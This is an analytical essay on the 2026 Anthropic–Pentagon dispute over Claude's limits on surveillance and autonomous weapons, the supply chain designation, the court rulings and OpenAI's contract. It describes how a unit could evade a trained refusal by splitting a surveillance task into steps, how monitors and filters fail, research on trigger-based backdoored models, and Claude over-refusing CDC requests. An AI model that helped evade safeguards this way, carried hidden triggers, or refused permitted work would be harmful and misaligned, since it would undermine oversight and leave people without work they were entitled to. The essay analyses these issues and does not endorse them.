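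The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by directing officials, in his AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

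According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The question made matters worse, and defence officials began to doubt that they could rely on Claude. The court record doesn't show what worried the executive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to the use.

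At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

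Amodei publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the two threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

He gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might eventually prove necessary. He also argued that the law on surveillance was out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

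### The order to remove Claude

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. Yet that same morning, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on contract wording.

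The deadline for removing Claude moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. In a memo of 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that a second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. It was almost identical to the first but omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A week before the second memo, Judge Lin had temporarily blocked the designation challenged in her court.

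The March memo also required contractors to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. CBS News reported that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and that only Davies could grant an exception. She could do so "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The work had to be mission-critical, with no viable alternative, and the unit had to submit a plan to reduce the risk.

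The military probably had to phase Claude out gradually. It was using Claude in its operations in Iran, and Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, expected that even starting to replace it there would take over a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Removing a model in the middle of a war can easily be more dangerous than keeping it. But the six-month phase-out makes it harder to believe that officials feared sabotage, since they would hardly have left a suspected saboteur's product in place for that long.

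### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
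| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No |

Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In the California case, the government backed away from this claim because undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not do this. Once the company has delivered a model for use on the department's systems, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or read users' requests. The court therefore described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

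The appeals court focused on what Anthropic does before delivery. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks to be manipulation, regardless of the supplier's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". He wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might redesign Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorised, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

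Both courts can be right about the technology, because Anthropic cannot access a model already on a military network but decides how the next one will behave. However, the appeals court reads "manipulate" so broadly that nearly every commercial language model would meet the definition, since nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. In a critical account, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

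Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

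Full appeals courts rarely agree to rehear a panel's ruling. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely in Anthropic's case, because the full D.C. Circuit has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The ban was still in force in late November. Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities" or supply chain work, which does not rule out other uses. He also said that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development. But the conservative site RedState, in its account of the appeals ruling, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

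### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon covering classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

OpenAI claims these limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because they don't depend on a usage policy alone. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI also runs its own safety software around the models, including classifiers it can update. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. The company can end the contract if the department breaks it.

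OpenAI published part of the contract, and the published wording is narrower than the company's summary. The table's surveillance row includes an amendment of 2 March.

| Use | OpenAI's summary | Published contract wording |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | No use to "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data |
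| High-stakes automated decisions | No use | No use for decisions that need a human's approval under the same laws and policies |

The clause on weapons leaves the widest gap, because the department's directive does not ban autonomous weapons. If officials approved a defensive weapon that fires at incoming missiles without an operator's decision, department policy might not require human control, and the clause would then permit a model to direct the weapon. OpenAI's summary would forbid that use. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, because it bars a model only from decisions that another rule already reserves for a person.

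OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence about testing cites the weapons directive by date, but the sentence that limits the use of weapons refers to law and department policy without a date. The unpublished parts of the contract may resolve this.

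The company's other answer is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which cloud-only deployment rules out. This is true of a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio, but a weapon with a working data link could receive instructions from a model in a data centre. Cloud hosting therefore rules out some autonomous weapons and makes others less practical, but it does not prevent the use of a model to rank targets at headquarters.

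The amendment made the surveillance clause much better. The original clause prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which might have allowed monitoring under fairly weak constraints. The new wording covers purchased data, the example in Amodei's statement. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for dispute over whether the clause applies to an analyst who collects Americans' data while looking for foreigners.

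The amendment also weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, because the department could evidently accept a written limit on surveillance. The Pentagon might reply that OpenAI's clause only restates the law, whereas Anthropic wanted limits beyond it. That is a real difference in principle, but it may have little practical effect.

Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, but OpenAI describes its red lines as "generally shared" by several other leading developers. The January instruction covers any contract for AI services, so it applies to Google and xAI, and to the agreements for classified networks that followed in May 2026. A contract with only the "any lawful use" wording adds no restrictions to existing law, and its limits change whenever the law or the department's policy does.

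### What each kind of limit can enforce

Suppose an intelligence unit buys phone-location records for an American city and asks an AI model to list everyone who attended two protests. The model's supplier has prohibited domestic surveillance, but the unit is working on a classified network where the supplier cannot read its requests.

| Limit | What it can do here | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Tell staff that the task is forbidden | The supplier never learns of the breach |
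| Contract clause | Give the supplier a legal claim | The supplier has no evidence, and the wording may be open to dispute |
| Trained refusal | Decline the request without the supplier's involvement | The unit rewords the task or splits it into steps |
| Supplier's filter | Block the request automatically, if the filter runs inside the network | The supplier cannot check the filter's mistakes |
| Withdrawal of service | Stop all use, if the supplier hosts the model | The supplier doesn't know there is a reason to withdraw |

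A usage policy and a contract clause are similar in that a customer normally agrees to both. The main difference is that the supplier writes the policy, while the two sides negotiate the clause. Either can influence behaviour even when nobody outside is watching, because most officials try to follow the rules and a lawyer who reviews a project that would break them may stop it. But if the military unit goes ahead anyway, the supplier will probably find out only from a leak.

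A trained refusal stays with the model on any network, but the text of a request may not show that the request is prohibited. The same request would be permitted if the phones belonged to foreign agents abroad, and the model has no independent way to check whose they are. The unit could also split the task by asking the model first to match phones to home addresses, then to find phones that were at two places, and doing the last step in a spreadsheet.

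Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a general might reasonably wonder what else a model will refuse.

A filter's usefulness depends on what happens after it flags a request. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of each request, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If the request in the protest example received a high score, the company would not know. OpenAI's arrangement could work better because the company runs the filters and has staff with security clearances who might be able to review flagged requests. OpenAI has not said how many such staff it has or what they are allowed to see.

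The number of staff who review flagged requests matters. If people send a million requests a day and ten are prohibited, a filter might catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag one in a thousand of the rest. Reviewers would have about 1,009 requests to check each day. At five minutes each, that is 84 hours of work, enough for ten or eleven people. A handful of engineers with other duties could check only a sample.

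Withdrawing service is the most powerful and the clumsiest way for a supplier to enforce its limits. Anthropic could decline to supply its next model but could not switch off the one already on the network. A company that hosts its model in the cloud may be able to cut off access, but this would also end every lawful use, including intelligence work on which soldiers' lives may depend. A responsible supplier would therefore hesitate to do it over a single breach.

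All five devices would work better if someone independent could inspect the logs. That person need not work for the supplier. For example, a cleared inspector who reports to Congress could read a random sample of requests and publish the number of breaches without revealing secrets. Independent inspection would also protect the department from false accusations.

### Who should decide what the military may do

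The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a chief executive whose terms of service restrict the armed forces. The department said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Vendor limits also pose a practical difficulty, because if five suppliers each had their own rules, an officer would have to know which model was behind a tool before knowing what it was allowed to do.

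The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, the two limits would have restricted the military little. But his statement also supports the Pentagon's view that the dispute was about who decides. A government could sensibly reject a limit it never expected to reach, because accepting it would encourage the next supplier to ask for more limits.

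Amodei replied that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas" and not operational decisions. This distinction is fair for a prohibition fixed before a contract begins, but less convincing if exceptions need a phone call. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have interfered more than a stricter, fixed prohibition, because a company executive would have had a say in an operation already under way.

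The accountability argument justifies ending the contract, and Judge Lin agreed that the department may choose its suppliers. But the argument doesn't justify telling every defence contractor to stop all business with Anthropic, because a company that declines a job hasn't taken over anyone's decision.

Anthropic argues that a supplier knows its model's weaknesses and should be free to refuse uses the model can't handle. An aircraft manufacturer similarly states a maximum load, and no one treats this as taking over military command. The comparison fits the limit on autonomous weapons quite well, because Amodei presented that limit as a judgement about reliability. He also offered to work with the department on research to improve the models, but the department did not accept. His statement gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far the models fall short or what result would persuade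 Anthropic to lift the limit.

The comparison fits the surveillance limit poorly. Anthropic raised one technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But the main objection is that mass surveillance is wrong even when it works, and a developer's technical knowledge gives it no special authority on that question. A company may still refuse on moral grounds, as a person may refuse a job, but the proper remedy for an outdated surveillance law is a new law, which would bind every supplier and the government itself.

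### Limits that can change during an operation

The Pentagon's more practical worry is that a model could stop carrying out requests when soldiers need it. Thayer (2026), a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who supported the government in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. The concern is legitimate whatever the supplier's motives, because a planning tool that starts refusing requests can endanger people as much as one that breaks down.

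The evidence in the California case suggests that Claude Gov carried little of this risk. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government later said it feared that Anthropic might secretly build an unwanted behaviour into a model in advance. Betley and colleagues showed that this is possible in principle, with models that misbehaved only after a trigger. But the same could be true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" systems.

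The risk of a sudden change is greater in OpenAI's arrangement because the company hosts the model and can update its classifiers while the military is using it. An update meant to catch illegal surveillance might start blocking lawful requests to track enemy soldiers. The Pentagon accepted this form of control from OpenAI after wrongly attributing it to another supplier. It may trust OpenAI more, or it may have obtained assurances that OpenAI did not publish.

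Neither company can avoid a trade-off. A supplier that can see and block requests can enforce its limits, but it can also disrupt an operation by mistake. Handing over a fixed model removes that risk, but also most of the supplier's ability to enforce its limits.

A contract could reduce the danger by treating changes to the filters like changes to any other critical software. The supplier would give notice, the department would test the new version on recent requests, and the old version would stay available for a set period. In an emergency, a named officer could override a block without calling the supplier, and the system would record the override for the independent inspector to review.

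### Accuracy in the uses that both sides accept

Heidy Khlaaf, who proposed writing an operational design domain for each use of a general-purpose model, objects that the argument over red lines leaves out accuracy. The two sides disagreed about uses that the Pentagon said it did not want, but agreed on intelligence analysis and operational planning. The military was already using Claude for both, and wrong answers there can also get people killed.

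The hypothetical model that ranks targets for an officer would cross neither of Anthropic's red lines, because it does not select and attack targets without a person. OpenAI's limit on weapons would probably allow it too. If the model's output described a clinic as an ammunition store and the officer approved the strike, no one would have breached the contract.

Anthropic has a partial answer, because it objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of accuracy. But its limit applies only when no human is in the loop, so it doesn't cover a hurried officer who approves a list of ten targets.

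OpenAI's published contract wording addresses accuracy in one place, where it repeats the directive's requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems be rigorously tested in realistic conditions. The requirement sets no acceptable error rate, and it may not cover planning tools that are not part of a weapon.

A contract or an internal rule could go further and make each permitted use depend on a test result. The department already compares new Claude models with earlier baselines and with human answers before it approves them. It could also set a pass mark for each job. For example, a model might be allowed to summarise intelligence for a targeting cell only if, in tests on documents like those the cell uses, it confused two sites in fewer than one in a thousand reports. The supplier would not need to read anyone's requests. The department would have to decide how many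 mistaken strikes to risk, a decision that properly belongs to an elected government.
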